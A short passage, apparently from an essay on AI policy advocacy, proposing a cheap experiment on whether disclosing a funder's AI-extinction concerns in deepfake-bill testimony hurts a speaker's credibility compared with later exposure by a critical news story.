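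Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. They could write two versions of testimony for a deepfake bill, identical except that in one the speaker adds that her group's main funder fears human extinction from AI and that she hopes the law will lead to wider controls. Half the readers of each version would later read a critical news story that reveals the same facts. Comparing the four groups would show how much the disclosure hurts the speaker, how much the news story hurts a speaker who kept quiet, and whether the story still hurts one who had already disclosed the facts. Testing legislative staff as well as the public would make the results more useful to campaigners.
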